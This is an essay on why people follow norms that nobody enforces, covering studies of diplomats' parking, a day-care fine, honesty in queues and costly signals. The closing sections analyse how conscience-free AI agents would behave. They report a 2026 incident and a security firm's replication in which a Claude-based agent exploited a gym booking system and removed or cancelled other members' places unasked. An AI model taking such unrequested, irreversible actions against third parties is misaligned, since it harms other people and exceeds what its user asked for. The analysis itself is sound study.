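In Milgram's New York study, a lone queue jumper met no objection about half the time, yet most people wait their turn. Some of them presumably wait because jumping would feel wrong. To measure that feeling, researchers need people who face no sanction. UN diplomats in New York were in this position until late 2002, because immunity let them ignore parking fines.

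### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

New York City could ticket diplomats for illegal parking but couldn't make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries. In 43 percent of the violations, the car was in a no-standing or loading zone, typically blocking someone else's driveway or business entrance, and in 7 percent it blocked a fire hydrant.

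A purely selfish driver who faced no legal penalty would have parked wherever he liked, so the standard economic model of crime predicts many violations by diplomats from every country. The table shows yearly unpaid tickets per diplomat for some missions, before and after the city gained a way to punish violators.

| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Before November 2002 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
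| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 29 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 47 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

In the earlier period, 22 countries had average numbers of unpaid tickets that round to zero. Two of them, Oman and Turkey, got tickets but paid them, so they too followed a rule that nobody could enforce.

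Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. For missions of the same size, a country with Norway's corruption score would be expected to have about 80 percent fewer violations than one with Nigeria's. But the score doesn't reliably predict how any single country's diplomats behave. Kuwait was rated less corrupt than average and had the worst record, while Colombia and Ecuador were rated more corrupt than average and had no unpaid tickets.

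Fisman and Miguel still found a link between corruption and parking tickets after taking income into account, which matters because richer countries could have rented more parking spaces. The link also held for tickets issued at night and more than five blocks from the UN, when few diplomats could have been on official business.

The well-behaved diplomats may have feared punishment at home, such as a bad report or an embarrassing newspaper story, in which case sanctions rather than conscience would explain their restraint. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting didn't leave New York any sooner. Fisman and Miguel accept that neither finding rules out less public penalties.

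Diplomats also broke the rules more often the longer they stayed. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel think that time in the city wore down the norms these diplomats had brought. But some of their early restraint may have been caution. Newcomers may have been unsure how far their immunity went, and grown bolder after ignoring a few tickets without trouble.

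In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98 percent, from roughly 17 a year per diplomat to one every three years. By comparison, the difference between Nigeria's corruption score and Norway's is associated with an 80 percent drop in violations. The threat of losing his plates therefore affected the average diplomat's parking far more than the norms he brought from home, although Norwegians had followed the rules without it.

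### A fine that made parents later

A sanction can also make people less likely to follow a rule. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at 4 pm. When a parent came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract didn't mention any penalty for lateness.

The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. That was about $2.70, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Twelve weeks later, these centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason. The other four centres never had a fine. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

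| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. All six centres finished with more late pickups than they started with. Across the centres' 202 children, the share of late pickups rose from about 5 percent to 11 percent, so most parents still came on time. Some of those parents no doubt had nothing to gain by coming later, so the 89 percent of pickups that were on time can't all be credited to conscience.

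The best-known explanation is that parents began to treat the fine as a price. Before, they might have felt they shouldn't abuse the teacher's generosity. Afterwards, they could see the extra time as a service and buy as much as they liked without guilt. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe this as the fine crowding out parents' internal social motivations.

This explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks. Once the price was gone, the old duty should have returned, at least in part. Parents got used to the fine within a few weeks, so four weeks seems long enough for them to start getting used to its absence. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. Another problem is that the money went to the owner and the teacher who stayed late got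 nothing extra, so a parent who thought he was paying her was wrong.

"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on conscience. Parents didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and the owner might have expelled the child. By announcing a small fine, she revealed that she was lenient and that a fine was the worst she would do. Cancelling it didn't make her seem any stricter. This explains, without an extra assumption, why parents kept coming late in the last four weeks, after the fine was cancelled. It also explains why lateness rose gradually, since parents would test her reaction a little at a time.

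Suppose coming late is worth 15 shekels to each of two parents, Dan and Miriam. Dan sees a 1 percent chance that the owner will expel his child, which he would pay 2,000 shekels to avoid, so his expected sanction is 20 shekels. Miriam expects no penalty but would pay 20 shekels to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher. Both arrive on time. When the owner introduces a 10-shekel fine, Dan stops worrying about expulsion and Miriam stops feeling guilty, so both come late and pay 10 shekels for something worth 15. After the fine ends, they still come late but pay nothing.

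The figures for late pickups don't show whether a centre is full of Dans or Miriams, and Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot refute either account. They also suggest a third possibility, that parents have less reason to hurry once many others are late, because a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two.

Another experiment by the same researchers offers some indirect support for the price account. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. People who also got a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people offered nothing extra. Nobody in that experiment had to fear expulsion, so the mention of a tiny payment seems to have changed how people saw the task.

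An efficient agent could behave like Dan but not like Miriam, because it has no guilt to lose. It would come late whenever the delay was worth more than the fine, and some AI agents do comply less when told of a small fine. A large enough fine would make parents and agents punctual again. Gneezy and Rustichini note that many American centres charge larger fines that rise with the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

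### Claims that nobody can check

A queue that lets urgent cases go first depends on people being honest about how urgent their case is. In Allon and Hanany's model, selfish customers tell the truth only because a lie would harm them on later visits. If people also dislike lying, some will be honest even on a single visit.

Rodriguez, Ibrahim and Zhan (2025), in *On customer (dis-)honesty in unobservable queues*, modeled a manager who sorts customers by what they say about themselves. The customers in the model dislike both lying and waiting. The researchers' experiments confirmed that people dislike lying. The amount of lying depended on how the manager assigned priority but not on changes in the waiting times, whereas a purely selfish customer would lie more when a lie saved more time.

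Under certain conditions the manager does best with an honour system, which gives priority to everyone who claims it. Suppose half of all requests are urgent, with a waiting cost of 30 cents a minute, and half are ordinary, with a cost of 10 cents. All take equally long to serve. If half the people with ordinary requests lie, then for every 100 customers, 50 people with urgent requests and 25 liars join the priority line. Their waiting cost averages about 23 cents a minute, compared with 10 cents for the 25 honest people in the other line, so serving the priority line first still costs the group less than serving everyone in order of arrival. If everybody lied, all 100 would join the priority line and be served in order of arrival.

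Honest customers wait behind the liars. Rodriguez and colleagues find that a manager can sometimes do better by moving some of the honest customers into the priority line anyway. This breaks the *c*μ rule, since an ordinary request may then go ahead of an urgent one, but it also means customers lose less by telling the truth.

Thami (2025), in *Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism*, measured how many people lie about urgency in an online experiment with 696 participants. Pairs of people competed for two doctor's appointments, one immediate and one the next day. The immediate one was worth $5 more to someone with an urgent need and $1.50 more to someone without. A person who claimed urgency went ahead of one who didn't, and chance decided if both made the same claim. Claiming urgency therefore raised a person's chance of the immediate appointment by 50 percentage points, whatever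 the other person claimed. That was worth 75 cents on average to someone whose need wasn't urgent.

When claims were free, 49 percent of people without an urgent need said they had one. The other 51 percent gave up the 75 cents, although nobody would have punished them for taking it. In an earlier part of the experiment, participants could get a guaranteed $1.50, twice as much, by answering a simple question falsely, and doing so took nothing from anyone else. About half of them lied there too.

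Other participants had to pay 75 cents to claim urgency, which exactly cancelled the average gain from lying. Only 27 percent of those without an urgent need then lied. The fee reduced lying, whereas the fine in Haifa made more parents late, perhaps because the fee removed the whole gain, while many late parents must have valued their extra time at more than 10 shekels. Those who still lied did so even though it earned them nothing on average and Thami had told them that the truth would pay best.

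Honesty also depended on what people expected of others. Thami later offered participants a payment that depended on how their group had behaved earlier. In some groups, they would receive it only if nine out of ten people had been honest, and in others only if nine out of ten had lied. This gave them a reason to answer as if they were among honest or dishonest people. With the fee in place, 18 percent of those without an urgent need lied when the payment required an honest group, and 35 percent lied when it required a dishonest one. This fits Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people prefer to follow a rule if enough others do.

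The rate is not always half. Thami cites an analysis of 90 earlier experiments, which found that people on average give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying, partly to appear honest and partly because they prefer to tell the truth.

### Turning down money for a place in line

In a field experiment, a stranger offered people waiting in line up to $10 to let him cut in. Most agreed, but few took the money. A selfish person would instead refuse any offer worth less to her than avoiding the extra wait, accept any offer worth more, and keep the money.

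Larger offers therefore probably won more consent by showing that the stranger was in a hurry, not by compensating people for waiting. Oberholzer-Gee (2006) concludes in *A Market for Time* that such efficiency considerations influenced people's willingness to let the stranger in. He also finds that people felt obliged not to exploit a shortage.

Somebody who lets the stranger into the line and then turns down his $10 would apparently rather go without the money than feel that she had taken advantage of him. Some people could have refused because they suspected a trick. Some may also have thought that the place wasn't entirely theirs to sell, because everyone behind them would wait longer too and get no share.

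People may also dislike exchanging time for money at all. In experiments by Exley and Kessler, subjects divided time and money between other people. They often equalised the time or the money separately, even though they could have equalised the total value, and they were more likely to do this with time. Exley and Kessler think this helps explain why many people find it repugnant to turn money into time.

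An efficient agent could exploit this restraint. If one person in five takes the $10, a successful offer costs the agent only $2 on average, so it could make the offer even when its principal was in no particular hurry. The offer is a believable sign of urgency only while few people use it this way.

Dold and Khadjavi (2017), in *Jumping the queue*, designed a laboratory game to study what a third person would object to when two people make a deal in a queue. Two of the three players can bargain over a queue jump, and the third can punish it. The design separates three motives that are hard to tell apart in a real queue. Selfish players care only about what they receive, while inequality-averse players also care about how evenly the players end up. Players with procedural preferences care whether people kept to the queue, whatever the outcome.

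The difference matters most when a trade benefits both traders and leaves the third player no worse off. A selfish player wouldn't punish the trade if doing so lowered their own payoff. An inequality-averse player would object only if the trade left the payoffs too uneven, while a player with a strong enough procedural preference would punish it regardless. The U2 fans who objected even to people cutting in line behind them may have such a preference, though they were only answering a survey and gave up nothing by objecting.

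### Where the restraint comes from

Diplomats from different countries did the same job in the same part of Manhattan but behaved very differently, and upbringing is the obvious explanation. However, national averages can't show whether a Norwegian parked legally because his parents had taught him to or because he knew what his colleagues would think. Either way, the increase in violations over time suggests that such habits can weaken where others ignore the rule.

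People also want to think of themselves as honest, and they care about the person they might harm. The results of a study of lost wallets are hard to explain without at least one of these motives. Silicon Canals describes how Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and two colleagues had 17,303 supposedly lost wallets handed in across 40 countries. Of the people who received a wallet, 40 percent emailed the owner when it contained no money, and 51 percent did when it contained a modest sum. A selfish person should have been less likely to write when there was money to keep, but keeping a wallet with money in it also hurts the owner more and feels more like theft.

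Still, about half of those who could have kept the money never got in touch. Some may not have bothered, since writing an email takes effort, whereas a Norwegian diplomat could obey the rules by parking somewhere else. Circumstances matter too. *Unexpected waiting corrupts* (2024) links unexpectedly long waits to immoral behaviour, and suggests that a patient who has waited longer than expected may exaggerate his symptoms to see a specialist sooner. If so, people in a queue are least honest on the days when a false claim delays the most people.

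A pure optimizer has no upbringing, no wish to see itself as honest and no sympathy for the next person in line. It would ignore the parking tickets, claim urgency whenever doing so carried no penalty, and keep the wallet unless it expected a reward for returning it. Its designers could make it behave differently by including honesty and concern for others in its goals.

In Thami's experiment, a false claim gains an agent 75 cents and costs the other patient about $1.19 on average, since one patient in four has an urgent need. An agent that cares about the other patient's money at least 63 percent as much as its principal's would therefore tell the truth. This honesty is less dependable than honesty that comes from a dislike of lying, because if the agent learned that the other patient's need wasn't urgent either, the expected harm would fall to 75 cents, and the agent would lie unless it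 cared about both patients' money equally.

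## Courtesies that work because they are costly

An agent without a conscience can still have reason to follow a custom that wastes its time, if other people choose their partners by whether they follow it. The legal scholar Eric Posner built a theory of norms on this idea in *Law and Social Norms* (2000). He argues that people give gifts and observe formal manners to show that they care about future dealings.

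### Gifts as evidence of patience

The prospect of later business keeps a trader honest only if he cares enough about the future, and strangers can't see how much he cares. In an interview with the University of Chicago Chronicle, Posner called patient people "good types" and people who want their payoffs now "bad types". He described them by their discount rates. A good type has a low discount rate, which means a discount factor close to 1.

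Anyone can claim to be patient. It is more convincing to spend money now on something that only a long relationship would repay.

Suppose Clara is looking for a business partner. An honest partner would earn $100 a year, starting now. A cheat would make $250 at once, and Clara would never deal with him again. Honest dealing is worth 100/(1 − δ) dollars to a partner with discount factor δ. A patient man with a δ of 0.9 values this at $1,000, so he would stay honest. An impatient man with a δ of 0.5 values it at only $200, so he would cheat. The partnership is therefore worth $1,000 to the patient man and $250 to the impatient one.

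Now suppose Clara deals only with men who first send her an expensive gift. The gift separates the two types if

value to an impatient partner < cost of the gift < value to a patient partner

| Cost of the gift | Patient man's net gain | Impatient man's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | $150 | Both |
| $300 | $700 | −$50 | Only the patient man |
| $1,100 | −$100 | −$850 | Neither |

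The gift doesn't need to be useful to Clara. If she could sell it for its full price, she might be tempted to collect gifts and then turn the senders away.

Rock and Wachter's *Meeting by Signals, Playing by Norms* traces Posner's theory to a formal model by the economist Michael Spence. In Spence's model, a signal takes able workers less effort than it takes others, so only the able workers find it worth sending. Clara's gift costs both men the same, but the patient man gets more in return.

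Whether the custom benefits everyone depends on how common impatient people are. Suppose Clara gains $1,000 from a patient partner and loses $400 to a cheat. If half the men she meets are patient, she gains on average by dealing with all of them, and the average joint gain is $925 per meeting. With $300 gifts, the joint gain falls to $850, because the gifts cost more than the cheating they prevent. But if only one man in five is patient, Clara would lose money on average by dealing with everyone, so without gifts she deals with no one. The custom then raises the average joint gain from zero to $340.

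### Doubts about the theory

Posner used this idea to explain gift-giving, voting, family law and commercial practice, among other things. *Norms and Signals* questions whether costly signals solve social dilemmas as often as he thought. By Posner's reasoning, people discriminate against ethnic minorities, keep to traditional gender roles and join demonstrations partly to show their patience, but the paper adds that the people who do these things most don't seem to be the ones his theory would predict.

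Wealth creates another difficulty. If a rich man minds losing $300 no more than others mind losing $30, he will send Clara the gift even if he is very impatient. A poor man who would make an honest partner may be unable to afford it. Clara could ask for time instead of money, but then a busy person might look impatient.

People also keep up some courtesies when they have no future dealings to protect, such as tipping at a motorway diner they will never visit again. In *Signaling or Reciprocating?*, a direct reply to Posner's book, the legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed reciprocity as a rival explanation. A traveller who wants to repay good service will tip whether or not anyone else finds out. Rock and Wachter treat signals and norms as complementary, and their title suggests that people find partners through signals, then follow norms in dealing with them.

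Hidden differences in patience may not be necessary either. In *Norms, Rationality, and Communication*, Engert offers a reputation-based theory that assumes neither a conscience nor such private information. *Norms in Law and Economics* makes a more basic objection, that a pattern of behaviour without supporting attitudes isn't a norm at all, and it excludes Posner's signals for that reason. This objection matters for defining a norm, but much less for predicting whether an efficient agent would send the gift.

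### What an agent loses by skipping the gift

An agent that judged Clara's gift only by its usefulness to her would cut it as waste, saving its principal $300 but losing him a partnership worth $1,000. An efficient agent would count both amounts and send the gift. In the compliance accounting, *C* is 300, *F* is 1,000 and the other terms are zero, so the agent needs neither punishment nor conscience to keep the courtesy.

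The same agent would skip the gift if its principal were about to leave the country, or if Clara couldn't connect the gift with him. It would also skip the gift if she already trusted him, unless she expected a gift every year and would take its absence as a sign that he planned to leave.

Using an agent doesn't weaken this signal, because the principal still pays the $300, but it does weaken a courtesy that takes time or attention. Suppose Clara asks for a long, thoughtful letter instead, and that both men would pay $300 to avoid writing one. If an agent can write it for $1, the impatient man gains $249 by sending a letter, so both men send one and Clara learns nothing by asking. But if she still turned away anyone who sent nothing, a man who stopped sending letters would lose the partnership, so the letters could continue for some time after they had stopped being informative.

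### Two minutes of effort on Freelancer.com

Job applications show what happens when a gesture of this kind comes to take almost no effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

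Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the post and written something specific to it. Near-copies of the worker's other proposals got no credit for being specific. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, roughly the time it takes to write a short thank-you note.

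Even this small effort was informative. Workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored tailored proposals. On jobs with a budget of $30 to $250, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
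|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score, proposals from the platform's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Value to employers of a one-standard-deviation rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring, so an employer who picked the most tailored one would tend to pick a worker who had spent less time on it. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent or who had used the tool.

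Part of the fall from $26 to $15 may have happened because employers read each application less carefully, as the average post attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. Galdin and Silbert partly address this by looking only at applications that employers probably considered. It is harder to explain in this way why scores lost any link to five-star jobs, although the post-ChatGPT figure is based on only 1,659 hired workers.

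Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing the signal affects hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing written proposals. In the model without proposals, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. More able workers tended to require higher pay, so they were at a disadvantage once employers had little besides price and past ratings to judge them by.

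The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody had to spend time on proposals. These results come from a simulation in which proposals carry no information, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The simulation may overstate how much hiring had changed by then, but AI tools have improved a great deal since.

Recommendation letters have a similar problem. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that recommenders in computer science already tend to be as positive as they can without lying, and that letters that seem AI-generated now make candidates even harder to judge. One of his readers would ignore an obviously AI-written letter, assuming the recommender didn't think the candidate was worth the trouble. That works only if the reader can spot such letters.

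### A conference that relied on restraint

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to rely on an informal protocol. Researchers knew it accepted only strong papers, and they typically held back weaker ones, though no rule required it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* calls this self-moderation, and the committee doubted it would survive AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them.

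Some of the earlier restraint probably came from the work a paper required. Suppose a researcher values an acceptance at $10,000 and a weak paper has a 5 percent chance of getting in. The attempt is worth $500, which doesn't justify two months of work but easily justifies an afternoon with an AI model. If she cares about her standing with the committee, she may still hold the paper back. A newcomer who has no standing, or doesn't know how strong a paper needs to be, has less reason to hold back.

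STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For the 2027 conference, the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast, and possibly many more without new rules. It introduced several, as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and anyone can read them.
- An author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

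STOC nevertheless listed 1,665 papers after the November deadline, about twice the earlier number and above the committee's range. The list predates the video deadline, so some papers may since have dropped out. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without the rules. A limit of five papers per person restrains those who would send more, but it doesn't prevent growth from newcomers who send one each.

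Publishing the submissions gives authors who care about their reputation more reason not to submit a weak paper. The video works more like Spence's signal, since explaining a proof is much easier for someone who understands it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be an author who is visible on screen, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

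Honest authors bear some of this burden too. Huiberts (2026) says in *The STOC Video* that she spent half a week on a video for an earlier STOC, though she enjoys making them and the committee doesn't ask for polish. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which may be why reviewers don't have to watch them.

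The video is an imperfect test of whether authors understand their paper. They may use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, so someone who barely understands the paper could perhaps read a good script to the camera. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Fortnow quotes hiring guidelines from a group of theory faculty that recommend blackboard talks or more mathematical interviews, and limit consideration to three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards.

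STOC lets authors write with AI if they disclose any substantial use, and tests their understanding separately. The position-paper track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS instead tried to preserve the effort of writing. It required people to write the final text substantially themselves, and asked for evidence of human engagement for 123 submissions, or 12.7 percent of the total (NeurIPS, 2026). Unlike STOC's approach, this one depends on telling human text from machine text.

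### Rules with no direct use

Some customs are costly to follow but have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. They add that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though cold arrows work too. The one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

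Posner might see the effort as a sign of each man's patience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest instead that silly rules help people find out whether their neighbours still enforce rules. In their model, members of a group meet in random pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, and a third person decides whether to break a rule against the victim. He complies only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the third person complies and loses 1 if he doesn't. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

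Belonging to the group benefits a member only if more than half of the group are punishers. Suppose 60 percent are, but one member is no longer confident of this and judges by how the bystanders she sees behave. After ten encounters over important rules, she has a 17 percent chance of having seen more non-punishers than punishers, and she may then leave a group that is good for her. If there are also nine encounters over silly rules for each one over an important rule, she will have seen 100 bystanders in the same period, and the chance falls below 2 percent.

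Simulations of groups with 100 members showed the same effect. When members lost little by showing they would punish, about 75 percent of the groups where silly rules governed nine in ten encounters survived a loss of confidence, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 percent of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them collapsed more often.

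One assumption of the model is that someone who punishes a silly violation will also punish an important one. There is reason to doubt this, because passengers in the Athens subway experiment corrected people who blocked escalators far more often than people who littered. Similarly, a village could strictly enforce its dress code and still ignore theft.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. They trained groups of eight simple neural-network agents to gather berries in a computer game. A berry was worth 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, the value of later berries fell to 1. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

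In some versions of the game, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others. Any of them could then zap it, which took 35 points from the offender and gave the punisher 15. A punisher that zapped an innocent agent lost 20 points instead. Agents did better with this taboo than without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They did better still when eating a harmless berry also changed their colour. The second taboo gave them more practice at punishing, a skill that worked for both berries, and more reliable punishment helped them learn to avoid the poison.

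These agents never faced the second-order free-rider problem, because the game rewarded them for punishing. The experiment therefore shows how agents might learn to enforce a rule, but not why an efficient agent would enforce one when doing so lowers its own score. An agent that already knew which berries were harmless would also break the silly taboo and eat the forbidden berry for 4 points whenever the chance of losing 35 points was below about 11 percent.

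Researchers have since turned to language models, which have already learned many human customs in training. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented silly norms to test whether such models can learn a community's rules from its members' reactions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also asked what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. Suppose 60 percent of people punish violations, and software replaces a quarter of bystanders. The software enforces important rules as often as people do but never enforces silly ones. People would then see only 45 percent of bystanders enforce the silly rules. Anyone who couldn't tell software from people might conclude that most members no longer punish violations, and might leave the group even though its important rules were as secure as before. If people could recognise the software, they could ignore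 it, but they would have fewer chances to learn whether their neighbours still cared about the rules.

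## What AI agents have done with rules that nobody enforces

The compliance accounting predicts how a software agent would behave if it felt nothing and nobody could trace it. An agent complies when *C* < *L* + *p* × *S* + *F* + *D*. This one feels no discomfort, so *D* is zero. Glares and remarks don't bother it, so the expected sanction is zero unless somebody can make its principal pay. If it opens a new account for each task, no reputation follows it and *F* is zero too. The condition shrinks to

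*C* < *L*

The agent therefore follows a rule only if it would immediately lose more by breaking it than it gives up by complying.

| Situation | Given up by complying (*C*) | Lost at once by deviating (*L*) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot on a busy path where everyone keeps right | A slightly shorter route | A collision | Keeps right |
| A shop queue where people close the gap | Nothing, since it can't get in | The time spent trying | Waits |
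| A shop queue where people let intruders past | The minutes it would save | Nothing | Jumps |
| An online waiting list that the website protects | Nothing, since it can't move up | The time spent trying | Waits |
| An online waiting list that anyone can rearrange | A better place | Nothing | Takes the better place |
| A thank-you note to a host its principal will never see again | The price of writing it | Nothing | Sends nothing |

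Two of these predictions change if other people can identify the principal. A gym can expel a member whose agent tampers with a list, and an efficient agent would take that risk into account. The agent also has a reason to write a thank-you note if the host might invite the principal again. If a note costs one cent and another evening is worth $40, the note is worth sending if it raises the chance of an invitation by more than one in 4,000. An efficient agent might therefore send more thank-you notes than people do, though hosts would soon learn to ignore them.

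### Patient, but in too many queues

An agent that barely minds waiting has little reason to push in when only time is at stake, but it also has little reason to avoid a long queue. In the example based on Naor's model, people whose time was worth 30 cents a minute stopped joining once there were ten in the queue. An agent whose time was worth 0.3 cents a minute would keep joining until there were 1,000.

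That would be harmless if the queue held only agents, because the wait wouldn't matter. In a mixed queue, agents crowd people out. A person who finds ten or more already in line goes home, so if agents keep the line at ten or more, no people join it.

Waiting lists have a similar problem. Suppose a place in a gym class is worth $10 to a woman, each full class has a 5 percent chance of a place opening for her, and joining a list takes two minutes of her time, worth 60 cents. The chance is worth only 50 cents, so she doesn't join. If an agent can join for one cent, it will put her on the lists for many classes. If the chances are independent, being on 20 lists gives her a 64 percent chance of at least one place, and adding another list is worth the cent until she is on 77.

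She can use only one place, and with 20 lists she has a 26 percent chance of getting two or more. The agent gains nothing by giving back spare places, so it would do so only if the gym charged for absences or its principal cared about the people still waiting. If other members use agents too, every list grows while the number of places stays the same, even though none of these agents has broken a rule about waiting one's turn.

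### The gym case

In 2026, an agent in Australia came across a waiting list it could rearrange. Its user, software developer Andrew Bird, had built it to book popular gym classes. The agent ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a framework that lets a model carry out tasks for its user. ABC News reported the incident on 10 August, based on chat logs and screenshots from Bird. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April.

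The agent first found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), the agent called this a test and told Bird that he had moved "from #4 to #3 already". ACS reports that when Bird asked it to put the other member back, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

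Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says instead that Bird asked the agent to move him up. The difference may not matter much, since people often phrase a request as a question. He didn't ask the agent to remove anyone in either version.

The person in first place had no chance to refuse, and the website didn't block the agent. The accounting predicts that an agent in this situation will take the better place.

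But the agent didn't act like an efficient agent either. The removal meant that Bird needed three places to open in the class instead of four, so he gained only if exactly three opened. The person who had been first lost a place if even one opened. If there was a 10 percent chance of exactly three openings and Bird valued the class at $15, the removal was worth $1.50 to him. If his gym membership was worth $600, a 0.25 percent risk of losing it would have cancelled that gain. An efficient agent would have left the list alone if it thought the risk was too high, and otherwise removed all three people ahead of him.

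Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), cites the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. That describes the early bookings well. The removal looks more like carelessness, because the agent tested an action on a real person before checking whether it could reverse it.

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes the agent's manner as helpful rather than malicious. It suggested fixes and drafted an email warning the software provider about the problem, but only after he told it to. A person with an internalised norm against pushing in would probably have hesitated before the removal. The agent could recognise the problem and help report it, but this didn't stop it from acting.

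### Ten runs on an imitation gym

Aikido, a security firm, built an imitation gym website with the same weaknesses and ran ten conversations with the same model and framework. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that the agent got round a seven-day booking limit in nine of them. According to TechRepublic, it did so after the first user message in five of those nine. The agent was never asked to exploit a weakness. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking, then stopped on its own. In one of these, it admitted afterwards that it shouldn't have tried this on a real reservation and that "one real member did lose their spot".

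The difference between nine and two may mean that the model gives some weight to a person it can see it is harming. Booking early also harms other members, because it takes places from people who wait for bookings to open, but no particular person loses a reservation. A simpler explanation is that an agent able to book months ahead has little need to cancel anyone's place.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often an agent would do the same after an ordinary request. All ten opening prompts directed the model to examine the site's internals, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for consistent bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class. The sample is also small, and two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

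Aikido's researchers ran the model without extended reasoning and thought that turning it on would probably lead to more refusals. Aikido also sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about results like these. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Anthropic's own documentation makes the finding more believable. Before releasing Opus 4.6, the company recorded some increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, including taking risky actions without asking first. It judged this wasn't serious enough to affect the release.

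Oliver Smith, an Aikido researcher, suggests that safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests for something wrong and too weakly to indirect ones. If so, an agent might refuse to "throw someone off the list" but do it when asked to improve its user's position.

### A regulation with a small fine

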